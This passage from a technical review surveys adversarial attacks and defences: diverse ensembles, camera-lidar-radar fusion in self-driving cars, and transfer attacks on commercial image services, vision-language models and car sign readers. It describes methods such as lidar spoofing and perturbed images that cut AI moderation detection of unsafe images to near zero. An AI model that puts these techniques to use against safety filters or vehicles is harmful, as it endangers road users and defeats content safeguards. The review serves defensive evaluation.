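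Diversity training can substantially reduce transfer from outside surrogates. The 65.0% comes from a demanding test, in which Yang and colleagues attacked each image in 30 ways and counted it only if the ensemble got all 30 versions right. Adding members also helped, as a smaller DVERGE ensemble of three networks scored 51.0%.

About half of the advantage disappears when the attacker trains surrogates with the same method, which anyone who reads the paper can do. An engineer who relies on the 65.0% is therefore assuming the training method stays secret. Most of the rest disappears when the attacker has the ensemble itself.

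Adversarial training without a diversity penalty did better than DVERGE in both attack columns that allow a comparison, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by nearly 12 points. Combining the two methods recovered about half of that loss and slightly improved resistance to transfer, but did 8 points worse against a direct attack. Yang and colleagues think this is because a network of a given size has limited capacity, and fragile features take up room that robust ones could have used.

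In the row for Pang's penalty, accuracy was higher under the direct attack than under the surrogate attack, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as much damage as one with surrogates. Yang and colleagues suggest that the penalty may obscure the gradients, which makes a direct attack look weaker than it should.

### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

If the gradient turns quickly as the image changes, two networks can have perpendicular gradients at the image and still have class boundaries that run side by side a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) makes this precise by bounding the probability that one attack makes two models, F and G, give the same wrong answer chosen by the attacker:

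P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

- ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on ordinary images.
- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen answer before the attack.
- ε is the budget, here a straight-line distance, and B is the largest possible gradient length.
- S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients, over all inputs.
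- β limits how quickly a gradient can change between nearby inputs. A smaller β means a smoother model.

The bound holds only if the denominator is positive. Suppose the average losses add up to 0.1, ℓ_min is 4, ε is 0.5 and B is 2. For smooth models with β = 1, the bound is 5.7% if the gradients are identical and 4.9% if they are perpendicular. With β = 8, it is 34% for perpendicular gradients and does not hold for identical ones. With β = 10, it does not hold for either. The paper also proves a lower bound, which implies that smooth models with similar gradients share attacks.

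The proof uses the fact that no single change to the image can line up well with two perpendicular gradients. This holds no matter how the attacker found the change, so the upper bound also covers an attacker who knows both models. However, S, B and β are worst cases over every possible input, and training can control them only around the training images. The theorem explains the design, but certifying the trained networks requires other methods of proof.

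The TRS training method therefore penalises the absolute value of the cosine between the models' gradients. It uses the absolute value because a plain cosine penalty, like that of Kariyappa and Qureshi, rewards gradients that point in opposite directions, which would make the models contradict each other. TRS also penalises the largest gradient length in a small region around each training image, which pushes the models to be smooth.

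The researchers tested the theory by training one ensemble with the cosine penalty alone. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01 and 50 attack steps, its accuracy was 0.0%, compared with 50.5% for full TRS, 37.1% for DVERGE and 9.0% for Pang's penalty. Against a one-step attack with twice the budget, however, the cosine-only ensemble scored 56.1% and full TRS 44.2%, so anyone who had used only that attack would have chosen the worse defence.

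*TRS* also reports better resistance to attacks from outside surrogates. At a budget of 0.06, the TRS ensemble kept over 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble was below 6%. Under a direct attack with a budget of 0.02, the TRS ensemble's accuracy was 15.1%. The adversarially trained ensemble of three networks in the DVERGE experiments kept 59.2% at that budget, although the two papers' set-ups differ.

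Most of these figures, like Pang's 48.4%, come from the people who designed the methods. The DVERGE team did more than Pang's team to check its attacks, running some for up to 1,000 steps with almost no further loss of accuracy. Even so, a failed attack gives only an upper limit on how robust an ensemble is. On handwritten digits, TRS kept 93.0% accuracy against 50 steps of PGD but 1.4% against the strongest setting of an attack called EAD, which weighs the size of the change against its effect instead of keeping it within a fixed limit.

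*Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (2024), by another team, reported less favourable results when it applied diversity training to networks that plan short routes through 100 cities. The attacker alters the problem that the network has to solve. Under attack, three adversarially trained networks produced routes 0.295% longer than near-optimal ones. Adding the gradient penalty made no real difference, at 0.297%, and TRS did worse, at 0.528%, although on ordinary problems it was the best of the methods tested. Attacking a route planner is very different from slightly changing a photograph, so the result limits how widely the benefits of TRS apply but doesn't refute its results on images.

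### An ensemble inside one network

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, describes an ensemble that takes less compute because it uses a single network. The network receives copies of the image at several resolutions, with random noise added, and makes a separate prediction from each of many internal layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then taking the third-highest score for each class instead of the average. This is meant to force an attacker to mislead several layers at once.

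Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the design with AutoAttack, including a version meant for models that use randomness. They reported that, without adversarial training, it reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, but under their adaptive attacks it fell to 11% and 14%. They had first checked the original evaluation on a model built to have an adversarial example near every image, and the evaluation found only 60% of those examples.

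Their most useful step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, prepare the attack on that version, and transfer it to the real one. On CIFAR-10 this cut accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%. CrossMax had hidden the gradient without removing the weakness, so an attacker who knows the networks can prepare the attack on a voting rule that is easier to attack. More attack steps, a different loss and averaging over the random noise caused most of the remaining drop.

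The retest itself had an error at first. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so changes could grow to 160/255. Fort found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that a stronger version of the defence, using all 54 layers of its network, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test with the correct budget. That is higher than 14%, but it is for a different model and still less than half of the 48% first reported.

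Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what the image shows. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, labeled an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the attacked model had. Two images are weak evidence, and some of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found had no visible meaning.

### Evaluations since 2023

In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested improved error-correcting ensembles with adaptive attacks and found them more robust than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks. A version of adversarial training designed for these ensembles increased the advantage. Philippon and Gagné also note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

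More recent work often combines diversity with adversarial training, and *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists half a dozen such methods. The choice of diversity penalty may not matter much. *Two is Better than One* (2025) tried four, including Pang's, the gradient penalty and DVERGE, in ensembles of networks with most of their connections removed, and the results differed only slightly.

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure the diversity of a pool of models. They find the fewest altered versions of an image that together fool a chosen share of the models, then divide that number by the size of the pool. If it takes at least four versions to fool 17 of 20 models, the score at 85% coverage is 4/20, or 0.2. A lower score means the models share more weaknesses.

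One study compared three pools of handwritten-digit classifiers. The first varied only the random seed, the second also varied the training data and settings, and the third varied the architecture too. Against an attacker with full access to every model, the pool with different architectures scored highest, and it kept its lead as the attack budget grew. This agrees with the transfer experiments, in which a new seed gave little protection and a new architecture gave more.

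The same researchers then trained 20 of the diverse classifiers further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the classifiers fell substantially, although each one individually was about as easy to fool as before. Testing the classifiers one at a time would have missed this change. Two teams that use the same model to label their training data could lose diversity in this way without noticing.

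The score can also make a pool of models look more diverse than it is, which matters for a safety argument. The researchers search for one altered image that fools as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat with the rest. A better search might fool the whole pool with fewer images. Likewise, a single image that fools every channel might exist even if the search doesn't find one.

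## Attacks on combined cameras, LiDAR and radar

All the members of those ensembles received the same image, so an attacker who altered it altered every member's input. Channels with different sensors do not share an input, which makes them the most promising case for diversity. A camera records the colour and brightness of incoming light. A lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and times their return to locate each point they hit. A radar does much the same with radio waves, and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. Darkness and glare degrade a camera's image but have little effect on a radar.

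Many attacks affect only one of these sensors. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so the lidar's measurements barely change. A laser can add false points to a lidar's data, but by 2021 nobody had shown that the same laser fools a network that processes camera images. Security researchers therefore came to regard sensor fusion, which combines data or detections from different sensors, as a general defence. According to Cao and colleagues, this view assumes that if the attacker leaves one sensor alone, some fusion algorithm can always rely on it.

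### How fusion handles disagreement

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, sort fusion designs by the stage at which they combine the sensors:

- Early fusion joins the raw data, or features that need little processing, and a single network analyses the result.
- Mid-level fusion gives each sensor its own network and merges the networks' internal features. Later layers then detect objects from the mixture.
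- Late fusion keeps the sensors apart until near the output. In its purest form, each sensor has a complete detector, and a rule combines the two lists of detected objects.

Only systems with a complete detector for each sensor produce separate detections that can disagree. To compare them, a system typically projects each box from the LiDAR detector onto the camera image and treats two boxes as one object if they overlap enough, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) explain in *SoK*. Depending on the designer's rule, the system may keep an unmatched box, drop it, or give one sensor more weight.

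Early and mid-level fusion do not compare separate detections from each sensor. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, illustrate this with a layer that computes each fused feature as a weighted sum of image and lidar features. Suppose a network's score for a pedestrian is 0.4 times an image feature plus 0.6 times a lidar feature, both features equal 1 when a pedestrian is present, and the network reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.5. An attacker who pushes the image feature from 1 to −1 lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.2, so the network no longer reports the pedestrian, although the lidar feature has not changed. The image feature can cancel correct lidar evidence because it can become negative, whereas a camera detector with one vote can at most withhold that vote.

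Some systems process camera and lidar data in sequence. A camera network finds objects in the image, and a second network analyses only the lidar points that lie in the same direction. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the second network never receives the pedestrian's points. An attacker can therefore hide an object by fooling only the camera network. Fooling one channel is also enough when a system brakes only if all channels detect an object.

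### One object that misleads two sensors

Cao and colleagues tried to fool the camera and the lidar at once. They assume the attacker has full knowledge of both networks. The method starts from a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moves points on its surface by up to 2 cm in each direction. At each step, the program simulates the image and the lidar points that the altered object would produce, calculates each network's confidence that an object is there, and adjusts the surface to lower the sum of the two confidences.

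This works because both sensors' readings depend on an object's shape. A dent changes how the surface reflects light toward the camera, which alters pixel values. It also changes where the laser pulses land, which moves points in the LiDAR data. The attack therefore resembles the joint attack on two linear classifiers, except that the attacker adjusts a surface instead of pixels.

The researchers counted an attack as a success only if both networks missed the object. Such an attack defeats any rule that combines the two networks' detections. They paired each of two lidar networks, taken from different versions of Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, with each of two camera networks. They inserted the objects digitally into 100 recorded driving scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 25 mph.

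All four combinations detected every normal object. They missed the altered cones and benches in every scene, and they missed an altered toy car, big enough for a child to sit in, in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random dents of a similar size worked only 8% of the time, so the shape had to be chosen carefully. Against one combination, limiting each movement of the surface to 1 cm still gave 93% success with the cone, and a 0.5 cm limit gave 76%. In a survey of 105 people, participants generally thought the altered cone looked as innocent as the original.

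An object made for one combination fooled another about 75% of the time on average. However, the four combinations were built from only four networks, and for any source combination, two of the three possible targets shared one of its networks. The 75% figure is therefore weaker evidence about transfer to a system that shares no networks with the source.

The physical tests were narrower. Cao and colleagues printed an altered 75 cm cube and drove around it in a car with a roof-mounted lidar. Apollo's older lidar network detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames but the altered one in 1 of 108. The test did not include a camera, and the researchers then lost access to the car. To test both sensors, they printed a traffic cone at less than a sixth of full size, put it on a paper road, and recorded it with a phone camera and a smaller lidar. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of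 20 positions, while the system detected the normal cone at 19.

Finally, they put the cone in a driving simulator with Apollo controlling the car at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped before the normal cone in all 100. Both networks had missed the altered cone in every frame, so fusion had no detections of it to combine.

The study did not test fusion by a neural network or any system with radar. It optimised the object against both networks together, so it doesn't show how often the lidar network would miss an object shaped to fool only the camera network. An engineer would need that number to assess an attacker who knows one channel. For an attacker who knows both, the measured chance that both networks miss the object was at least 91%, compared with one in a million under the diversity argument.

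None of the defences the researchers tried came close to restoring the protection. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% for the cone, without harming detection of a normal cone. Retraining a camera network on altered objects cut the success rate to 69% for the bench. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the smoothing, and earlier work had shown how attackers can get around such filters.

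### Where fusion helped, and how attackers got around it

The best evidence that a second sensor helps comes from lidar spoofing. The attacker's device detects the lidar's pulses and fires its own laser pulses after a chosen delay, which places false points at a chosen distance. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simulates an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's software and adds up to 200 false points in the pattern of a partly hidden car. If the attack works, the victim's vehicle brakes for a car that does not exist.

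These naive attacks often worked close to the victim on detectors that used only lidar. Against three of the four fusion algorithms tested, they generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, and against some less than 1%, because the camera image contained no car where the false points were. The exception, EPNET, was prone to false alarms, and nearly 40% of its detections were wrong even without an attack.

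Hallyburton and colleagues then changed where the false points went. A single camera image shows an object's direction but does not directly measure its distance, so a car in the image is compatible with lidar points anywhere along the line of sight. Extending the car's outline from the image into space forms a widening region called a frustum. In a frustum attack, the attacker puts the false points inside this region, some way behind or in front of the real car. The camera network detects a car, the lidar data contain a cluster of points in the same direction, and the fusion algorithm treats the two as agreeing.

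All eight systems they tested were vulnerable to this attack, including five that used fusion. For nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one placement of false points succeeded. The researchers tried many placements per car and counted the car as vulnerable if any of them worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often than this result suggests. The attack needed few points. In one example, 20 false points drew the detection away from a real car that had returned 238 points.

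A false detection in a single frame has little effect on a car that tracks objects over time, so the researchers also tested sequences. Ten clusters of false points over two seconds made a nonexistent car appear to be heading for the victim. Five clusters in one second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away, which would cause adaptive cruise control to speed up. When they ran Apollo on altered recordings, it made an emergency stop for an object that was not there.

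On real hardware, the researchers moved false points steadily toward and away from a target car, but the attacking device and the victim's LiDAR stayed still. At the time, nobody had fully demonstrated how to keep such a laser aimed at a moving vehicle, so the attack was less practical on the road than in simulation.

### Attacks through one sensor

The frustum attack requires no knowledge of the victim's network, but an attacker who has the network can hide a real car through the lidar alone, even when the car is plainly visible in the image. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, did this to MVX-Net, a mid-level fusion network. They added false points above a car's roof and used the network's gradient to adjust their distances. To keep the attack realistic, they allowed only points that a laser could produce,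 on the lidar's fixed beam angles and with at most one point per beam. Adding 20 points hid 39 of 100 cars, and adding 200 hid 99. Distant cars were easier to hide because they return fewer points. The attack was tested only in simulation.

Cheng and colleagues attacked through the camera, which contributes less than the lidar to the accuracy of these systems. For BEVFusion-PKU, one of the six camera-lidar networks they studied, the developers reported a mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, of 0.227 with the camera alone, 0.649 with the lidar alone and 0.679 with both. One might expect such a network to perform almost as well with a misleading image as with the lidar alone.

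Cheng and colleagues designed a 2 by 2.5 metre printed patch to lie on the road in front of the car. In digitally altered scenes, it cut BEVFusion-PKU's precision from 0.824 to 0.353 and that of the related BEVFusion-MIT from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four networks were practically unaffected. But a one-metre patch on the back of a vehicle worked against all six, cutting that vehicle's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 that counted as a detection. The score from a seventh network, which had no lidar, dropped from 0.955 to 0.095, so accurate lidar data made the vehicle only slightly harder to hide.

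Their test with real photographs was modest. They photographed pedestrians with and without the patch in the scene, then used these photographs to replace the front-camera images in recorded driving data. The patch lowered the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar data came from the original recordings, so it did not show the same street as the photographs.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, compared attacks through the camera or lidar alone with attacks through both. They designed a single rooftop object to hide any car in a dataset from the network. They optimised its shape and colour against a mid-level fusion network, then repeated the process using only the lidar part or only the image part of the network's gradient. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that the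 network missed once the object was added, on a public dataset (KITTI) and a larger one from a fleet of self-driving cars (Xenith).

| Network and attack | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only, attacked through lidar | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Camera and lidar, random object | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and lidar, attacked through lidar | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and lidar, attacked through the image | 26.1% | 42.8% |
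| Camera and lidar, attacked through both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Adding a camera protected the network well against attacks through the lidar. But it also let attackers target the image, which was nearly as effective as attacking both sensors. On Xenith, the fused network was easier to fool than the lidar network alone, so adding the camera increased the risk from an attacker who could choose which sensor to attack.

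The objects transferred poorly between datasets, hiding 13% to 14% of cars. Adversarial training, combined with layers that suppress noise in the image features, cut the share of cars missed on Xenith from 43.2% to 3.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal scenes. This is much better than Cao and colleagues' result, but it applies to one kind of attack, and Tu and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to others.

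The training worked less well against false detections, which fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Some of these appeared far behind the object on the roof. The network attaches image features to lidar points by matching their directions, so a distant point can pick up features from a closer object if the match is off by a few pixels. Small mismatches are common because a lidar scans continuously while a camera takes its picture in an instant. An attacker who could delay one sensor's data might therefore cause larger mismatches without falsifying any measurements.

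### Cameras with radar

Zhou and colleagues tested five open-source systems that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. They corrupted one sensor at a time, without using knowledge of the networks. They blurred or distorted the camera images, which an attacker could do by putting a lens in front of the camera or playing sound at its stabilisation system. They also removed radar points, added false ones or changed the measured distances.

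The camera attacks did far more damage than the radar attacks. The strongest vertical motion blur cut the precision of both object detectors by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%. Making the radar's distances wrong by 200%, or adding false points equal to half the number of existing points, cut precision more, but still by less than 8%. The errors of one distance estimator, Cam&mmWave, became five times as large under the strongest blur but grew by less than 3% when it lost 70% of its radar points.

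Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks use radar. The object detectors usually generate candidate objects from the image and keep only the radar points that match one. They also learn to give doubtful points little weight. This limits the influence of false radar points, but also of correct ones. If the camera network proposes no candidate for a pedestrian, the radar points from that pedestrian have nothing to match.

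Low sensitivity to radar attacks is therefore poor evidence of redundancy. If a network's output hardly changes when most of its radar data disappear, the network probably relies too little on radar for radar to take over from a failed camera. Engineers could test this directly by removing the camera data and measuring how much the system still detects.

A system labelled "late fusion" is not necessarily protected either. DORN, one of the distance estimators, processes its sensors' data separately until late in the network and then merges the features, but its errors more than quadrupled under the strongest vertical blur.

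### Attacks on three sensors

Adding radar to a camera and a lidar should make a joint attack harder. Cao and colleagues suggested it as a defence, but warned that an object's shape also affects its radar reflections. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) attacked all three sensors with one type of cheap object. Two small objects were enough to hide another vehicle continuously from a real test vehicle.

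According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), each object made by Zhu and colleagues combines a smooth metal surface that deflects radar signals, a colour patch that misleads the camera, and reflective properties that interfere with the lidar. Cao and colleagues had used only shape to fool two sensors. An attacker can therefore make sensors fail together even if they share no physical weakness, by combining a separate attack on each sensor in one object.

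Khan and colleagues simulated a coordinated attack that combines an infrared laser with lidar spoofing to create false objects that both sensors appear to confirm. They have not demonstrated it on a road, where the attacker would have to synchronize the two. Their review of 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 found that most tested attacks on a single sensor and few examined fusion, so known attacks on three sensors may be few because researchers have rarely looked for them.

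### Can a system rely on the sensor that nobody attacked?

The assumption that Cao and colleagues describe is true in a weak sense. If an attacker fools either the camera or the lidar, an algorithm that ignores the fooled sensor will work. But a car needs one algorithm, which its designers must choose before they know which sensor an attacker will target.

Suppose the camera detector reports a clear road and the lidar detector reports an obstacle. There are two possible explanations:

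- A pedestrian is there, and a patch has hidden them from the camera.
- The road is empty, and someone has added false points to the lidar data.

Both cases produce the same two reports, so a rule that uses only the reports must make the same decision in each. Braking is wrong in the second case, and driving on is wrong in the first. No such rule can handle both attacks, even though one sensor is working correctly each time. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about alarms that compare sensors, which can detect a conflict but cannot determine which sensor to trust.

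A designer can accept one of the errors. Braking on either report is often sensible, though a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision.

A third sensor can settle a disagreement between the other two through a two-out-of-three vote, as long as both unattacked sensors are working. At night or in fog, the camera may contribute little, and an attack on the lidar or the radar again leaves two sensors in conflict. An object like the one Zhu and colleagues built defeats the vote in any conditions.

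The system can also check the raw data for signs of tampering. One defence, CARLO, rejects a detected car if too many lidar points appear to lie behind it, since a real car would block the laser. Hallyburton and colleagues found that nearly all successful frustum attacks passed this check. They also found that the check gives attackers a new way to hide a real car, by adding false points behind it until CARLO rejects it. This could work more than 40% of the time for cars 50 metres away.

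Identifying which sensor to trust might not be enough if that sensor does not measure the quantity that the attacker falsifies. In the frustum attack, the camera correctly shows the car's direction, but the attacker falsifies its distance, which the image does not measure directly. A radar measures distance and could contradict the false LiDAR points, although Hallyburton and colleagues did not test one.

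A system's fusion design also determines whether it can fall back on one sensor. The attacks that hid vehicles through the camera alone, or through false points above a roof, succeeded against networks that combine the sensors' data or features before detecting anything, and so have no separate lidar detection to fall back on. Apollo combines separate detections. Cao and colleagues tried to make both of its networks miss the object, and their success did not depend on the fusion rule.

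If a system runs a complete detector for each sensor and brakes when either one detects an obstacle, how hard it is to hide an obstacle depends on whether one physical change can affect both sensors. Attacking them with separate tools, such as a sticker and a laser, requires more equipment and precise timing. A printed cone that affects both requires neither, though the attacker needs access to both networks or good substitutes for them.

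## Tests on commercial systems

Most of the attacks on combined sensors assumed that the attacker had the victim's networks or good substitutes. Companies rarely publish the networks in their products, so an attacker usually has to rely on transfer from a surrogate. In the laboratory, researchers measure transfer rates on networks they trained or downloaded themselves, which often share training data with the surrogate. Transfer rates on commercial products have been much lower in some tests and just as high in others.

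### Cloud image services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They trained surrogate models on small public datasets, varied the architecture, depth, pretraining and training data, and used nine attack methods. For each of two tasks, naming objects and guessing a person's gender, they applied all 180 combinations to the same 200 photographs, which made 36,000 images per task. Each pixel value could change by up to a tenth of its range, about three times the common limit of 8/255, and the changes were sometimes faintly visible.

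Scoring was awkward because each service returns several labels from its own large vocabulary. For an image of a baseball, a service might return "sports" and "sphere". Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each class and ignored low-confidence labels. They counted an error when no acceptable label remained, and a match when the service returned the surrogate's wrong label. A match is not always an error, because a service can return both the right and the wrong label.

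| Service | Errors, average attack | Matches, average attack | Errors, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The first two columns average over the attacks prepared on ResNets for the object task. For the last column, the researchers moved every pixel up or down at random by the full budget and redrew the noise until it fooled the surrogate. This crude method beat the average attack on all four services. Moving every pixel this far makes the straight-line distance from the original image as large as the budget allows, and transfer depended much more on that distance than on the largest change to any pixel.

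These figures are shares of all images sent, including any that a service would have got wrong without the attack. Mao and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services. The ranking also depends on the attacker's goal, since Alibaba made the fewest errors but had nearly the most matches. Services that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were not reliably harder to attack.

Several laboratory findings did not carry over to the cloud services. Demontis and colleagues had found that attacks transfer better from simple surrogates. On the cloud services, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did about equally well on objects, and a 16-layer VGG network beat both shallower and deeper versions. The two teams defined simplicity differently, so this is not a strict contradiction. No family of architectures was consistently the best surrogate, although earlier work had favoured VGG. Pretraining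 a surrogate raised the match rate by about two points but lowered the error rate by about two, which is hard to explain if pretraining simply makes the surrogate more like the target. One-step attacks did still transfer better than their many-step versions.

### Newer attacks on commercial models

More recent tests mostly target vision-language models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten commercial models. As surrogates, they used three public versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The attacker alters one picture so that the model describes another picture of the attacker's choice. An attack succeeded if a judging model gave the descriptions of the altered and chosen pictures a similarity score above 0.5.

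With a budget of 16/255, the new attack's average success rate was 77.1%, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier attacks that used the same three surrogates. The earlier attacks compare pictures only at the surrogates' final layer, while the new one uses several late layers and penalises changes that work on some surrogates but not others. On six of the models, the new attack's success rate fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when the budget was halved to 8/255.

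These rates allow a test of deVadoss and Artzt's four-model design, which acts once three models agree. The attack succeeded on 77.2% of images for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6, 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 and 85.7% for Grok 4.3. If all four received the same images, the average image fooled 3.254 of them. Let *p* be the share of images that fooled at least three. The remaining images fooled at most two each, so

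4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) ≥ 3.254

and *p* is at least 62.7%. For most images, then, at least three of the four models would describe something like the attacker's picture, however their failures overlap.

The same arithmetic applies to content moderation. Nie and colleagues asked two models whether images contained unsafe material. The attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. A website that blocked an image if either model flagged it would miss at most 24% of the unsafe images before the attack and at least 90% after it, again assuming both models received the same images. *RAID* (2025) reports a small test of two commercial detectors of AI-generated images. Sightengine missed all 50 altered images and Hive missed 56%, so a site using both would also miss 56%.

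Diversity helped more against an attacker who did not optimise anything. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) took images that moderation services had flagged as pornographic and made simple edits, such as blurring them or removing their colour. Inverting the colours got 44.0% of the images past Amazon's service, but only 6.3% past Google's and 8.1% past OpenAI's. An attacker who relied on that edit would get few images past both Amazon and Google.

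An attack's success rate may also change with the next software update. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that one attack succeeded 69.0% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano but 32.9% on GPT-5 Nano. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that a different attack worked more often on the newer model, succeeding 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

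### Altered traffic signs and production cars

An attack on a car has to work after printing, in daylight and at changing distances. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign reader. Researchers have since tried a few attacks on production cars, and each used a single model.

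Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four car models from popular brands, all from 2023 or 2024. Each attack uses a printed pattern to hide a sign from the car. The researchers prepared every attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They then drove toward altered stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, so they tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, with three runs each.

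Twenty-eight combinations failed on every run and two succeeded on every run. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, C2. One worked only when prepared on Faster R-CNN, and the other only when prepared on YOLOv5. One of the two had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%, and the attack with the highest, 89.8%, never worked. None of the attacks hid a speed limit sign from C2.

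Wang and colleagues then found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view, until they pass its position. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and drove past the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must fool it throughout the approach, whereas one who wants to fake a sign needs to fool it only once. Braking when any channel detects an obstacle involves the same trade-off, but across channels instead of over time.

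If a system has *m* separate chances to detect a sign as a vehicle approaches, and an attack works on each with probability *x*, the attacker hides the sign with probability *x*ᵐ and fakes one with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, these are 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to printed signs that they filmed outdoors. Against six models not used to create the attacks, the average success rate for hiding a stop sign fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. For one attack that could either hide or fake a sign, the estimated success rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

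The formula assumes that successive moments are independent, but the same printed pattern stays in view throughout, so success at one distance probably makes success at the next more likely. If so, the true chance of hiding a sign is higher than the formula gives, and the chance of faking one is lower. Memory also doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks, since C1, the only car without it, resisted all six, and C2, the only car that failed, has it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and leave the other causes open.

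Faked signs have since worked on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but are detected as traffic signs. Two production cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The attack differed from those Wang and colleagues tested earlier, so memory may not explain the higher rate. Still, the earlier 6.67% is a poor guide to how often an attacker could make a car slow down.

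### Why an attack on a product fails

A low attack success rate can reflect lasting protection. If a vehicle remembers signs it has detected, even an improved adversarial pattern has to hide a sign throughout the approach. Tracking, planning and control can also compensate for detection errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect once these other components were running.

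An attack may fail on a commercial system because the attack is old. Wang and colleagues tried three, from 2018, 2019 and 2022. Nie and colleagues roughly doubled the success of earlier attacks with the same surrogates and budget, so a product that resists the methods published so far may not resist newer ones.

The surrogate may also be a poor match for the target. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) tested printed-style patches that make one person's face pass for another's on three commercial face-recognition services. Preparing the patches on several networks instead of one raised their success rate from 3.5% to 75.5% on Face++, from 0% to 5.5% on Alibaba's service and from 6% to 19.5% on iFLYTEK's. Someone who had tested only the single-network patches would have concluded that Face++ was about as safe as the others.

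Printing and camera losses probably explain only part of the failures on cars. When Wang and colleagues printed the three attacks and filmed them outdoors, the attacks still hid the sign from the networks they were built for in 48% to 87% of frames on average. But success varied greatly with distance. One attack worked in 89% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres, and a production car's own camera could widen such gaps.

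An engineer can separate these causes only by changing one at a time, for example by running the product's own model on the printed sign with full access. If a white-box attack on that model also fails in the car, the rest of the system is providing protection. If it succeeds, the earlier attack failed because the attacker didn't know enough about the model, and later attackers may know more.

### Why a failed transfer test does not establish independence

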